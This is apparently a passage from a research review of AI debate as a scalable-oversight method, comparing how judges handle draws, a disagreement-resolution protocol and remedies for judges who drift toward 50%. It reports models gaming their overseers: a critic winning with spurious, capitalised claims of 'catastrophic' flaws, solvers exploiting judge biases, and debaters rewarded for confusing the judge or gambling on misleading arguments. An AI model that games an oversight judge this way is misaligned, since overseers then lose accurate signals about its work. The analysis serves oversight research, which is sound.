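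In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also allowed draws. Debate then did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse. This is the closest available evidence on how a middle verdict affects training, but it is limited. They do not report how often the judge called a draw or whether the draws were justified. They mention these runs together with others in which the critic did not learn, and conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver. That may explain the results when the critic did not learn, but not why draws would do harm.

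Another of their experiments fits the prediction that a hard-to-move judge slows learning. They stopped training the solver and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing that directly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too stubborn. A large λ would also slow progress, but they did not measure the judge's credences.

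The judge in these experiments was generally too easy to persuade. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that even with limits of 50 to 150 words, the critic resorted to capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic" flaw. They tolerate some of this because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic after training. For their purpose, correct solutions need to earn more than incorrect ones, and a moderate, constant λ would not change which earns more.

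Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent project with a similar design, in which the judge chose among three verdicts instead of two. The solver's accuracy still rose, while the critic learned to win with spurious criticism. No comparison isolated the effect of the third verdict.

### Letting the debaters settle the dispute

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose taking most of the decision away from the judge. Two models that disagree on a question look for the crux, meaning the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each turn, each model must either keep its answer or adopt the other's, so the models can't settle on a compromise. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the transcript and gives a final answer.

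Jiang and colleagues argue mathematically that this method beats debate when the judge is weak enough. Their argument relies on the following assumptions:

- One of the two starting answers is right and the other is wrong.
- If the models end in agreement, the judge almost always accepts their answer.
- If they still disagree, the judge almost always picks one of their two answers, and a more capable judge is at least as likely to pick the right one.
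- A judge with no ability of its own picks between the two answers at random.

In their version of debate, neither side may change its answer, so the judge always has to choose, and accuracy is close to 50% when the judge is very weak. For disagreement resolution, accuracy is at least 1 − 8β, ignoring the rare cases where the judge rejects an agreed answer. Here β is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in the right answer and its final choice (1 if right, 0 if wrong), taken for the model with the larger average.

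The near-chance result for debate follows largely from an assumption. Debate is meant to help judges who could not answer a question alone, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the weakest judges pick at random regardless of what the transcript contains, so debate cannot help them. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps a weak judge when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic still made its verdicts more reliable, and letting the solver reply to the critic improved them further.

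The guarantee for disagreement resolution is also weak in practice. It exceeds 50% only if β is below 1/16, or 0.0625. In the experiments, the models stated their confidence as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues counted as 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of 0.25², or 0.0625, so the formula can never guarantee more than 50% on this scale.

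The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of two stronger models was right at the start. The two models were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows the average accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
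| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A disagreement-resolution transcript | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, model pair and question set, and 8 of these differences were statistically significant. One model in each pair was right more often than the other, which may have helped disagreement resolution. A judge who always followed the more accurate model would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on samples in which each model was right about half the time, and disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations.

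Debate's accuracy averaged 49.2%, close to the predicted coin toss, but it ranged from 32.6% to 69.2% and was below 50% in 7 of the 12 combinations. Under the theorem's assumptions, accuracy should almost never fall clearly below 50%, so the judges must often have preferred the wrong side or given an answer that neither side defended. Neither error is splitting the difference, because a judge that shrinks its verdict toward the middle would still have picked the better-supported side.

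Disagreement resolution leaves the judge with little to do. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The debaters become the ones who readily give way. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, and in 36% of its moves it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and concede that a dishonest one would undermine either method. With stronger judges, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three percentage points. Jiang and colleagues trained no models, so nobody knows whether rewarding agreement would teach models to find the truth or just to agree.

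### Remedies and their costs

No single change deals with every effect of a middle-seeking judge.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Any pull towards one half, if the judge picks the likelier side | Loses the margin of victory and encourages long shots |
| Credences under a proper scoring rule | Gives the judge a reason to report honest probabilities | Needs known answers and a judge that can learn |
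| Recalibration on known answers | A stable pull | Fails if the pull changes from debate to debate |
| An estimate before hearing the sides | Shows how far the debate moved the judge | The judge may cling to its estimate |
| A default rule for ties | Always produces a winner | One side may gain by seeking a tie |
| Abstention | Keeps uncertain verdicts out of training | Wastes debates and can protect the weaker side |

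**Forced choice** removes the reward for apparent balance, because a side with p below one half loses however balanced the debate looks. It also gives that side a reason to gamble. Suppose p is 0.2 and a misleading argument has a 10% chance of raising it to 0.6, but otherwise lowers it to 0.1. Using the argument lowers the average p to 0.15 but raises the chance of winning from zero to 10%. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. They suggest that the judge could instead award a score between −1 and 1, so that a side gains nothing from a gamble that lowers its average score. Graded scores keep this advantage if λ is constant, but lose some of it if λ rises with apparent balance.

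Forced choice doesn't protect against a judge's other biases either. In one of Kenton and colleagues' tests, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it assessed one solution at a time.

A proper scoring rule, like the one Michael and colleagues used for their human judges, rewards honest probabilities. Guan and Hou used one in prover–estimator debate, a variant in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims, an estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover chooses which subclaim to examine next. They trained the estimator to minimise its squared error and rewarded the prover for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong. The debates still failed to produce truthful reasoning, because the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to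 a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and what training can achieve. But they started from a model with only about one billion parameters, so larger models may not fail in the same way.

Shrinkage would distort this variant because it adds most to the estimator's squared error where the evidence is most one-sided. A prover rewarded for finding errors would therefore be drawn to the subclaims least in doubt instead of the real point of dispute. This follows from the shrinkage formula, but Guan and Hou did not test it.

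**Recalibration** means estimating λ from debates with known answers and reversing its effect in other debates. This restores the probabilities if λ is stable but doesn't remove the reward for apparent balance. In the earlier example, A's reward rose from 0.26 to 0.38 when the debate looked more balanced. If the trainer corrects every report as though λ were 0.5, those rewards become 0.02 and 0.26, and the gain doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. The reward for a better argument also doubles, so confusing the judge remains as attractive as before relative to making a better argument. The trainer would need a separate correction for each level of apparent balance and would have to update these corrections as the debaters learned new tactics.

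Recording the judge's estimate before the debate helps to distinguish a pull towards 50% from a reluctance to change its mind. Suppose a judge starts with a credence of 20% in A and the debate warrants 80%. If the judge moves only halfway from its first estimate to the warranted one, it ends at 50%, which looks like an even compromise. If it instead pulls the warranted credence halfway towards 50%, it ends at 65%. The before-and-after ratings that Carro and colleagues collected already allow this kind of comparison. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. If each new statement is still reversing that opinion at the end, the debate has not settled the question.

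A default rule decides who wins a tie, as the burden of proof does in court. If ties go to A and A has a losing case, A can gain a whole win by making the debate look even, where a shared reward would give it only half. The default should therefore favour the side that is less able to create confusion, but that side may be hard to identify in advance.

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, avoid a fixed default for ties. In their system, a judge scores the advocates' arguments, a jury of language models votes on the winner, and any tied vote goes to the side with the higher total score from the judge. Neither side can count on winning a tie, though the side ahead on points has a reason to seek one. They also found that continuing a debate after the scores had settled changed only 6% of verdicts, mostly ties. Another round of argument may therefore be a better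 way to resolve a tie than a default. They did not test the tie-breaking rule separately.

**Abstention** means leaving a debate out of training when the judge is too unsure. Khan and colleagues' results give it some support. When they discarded human verdicts below a confidence threshold, judges of debates were more accurate than judges of consultancies at every threshold they tried. But a judge that shrinks its credences toward 50% would abstain too often. If the trainer discards credences between 40% and 60%, a judge with λ = 0.5 abstains from every debate in which the evidence warrants a credence between 30% and 70%. Abstention also spares the weaker side a defeat, so it can reward a debater for confusing the judge, just as a tie does. Irving and colleagues accept some loss of this kind, arguing that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."
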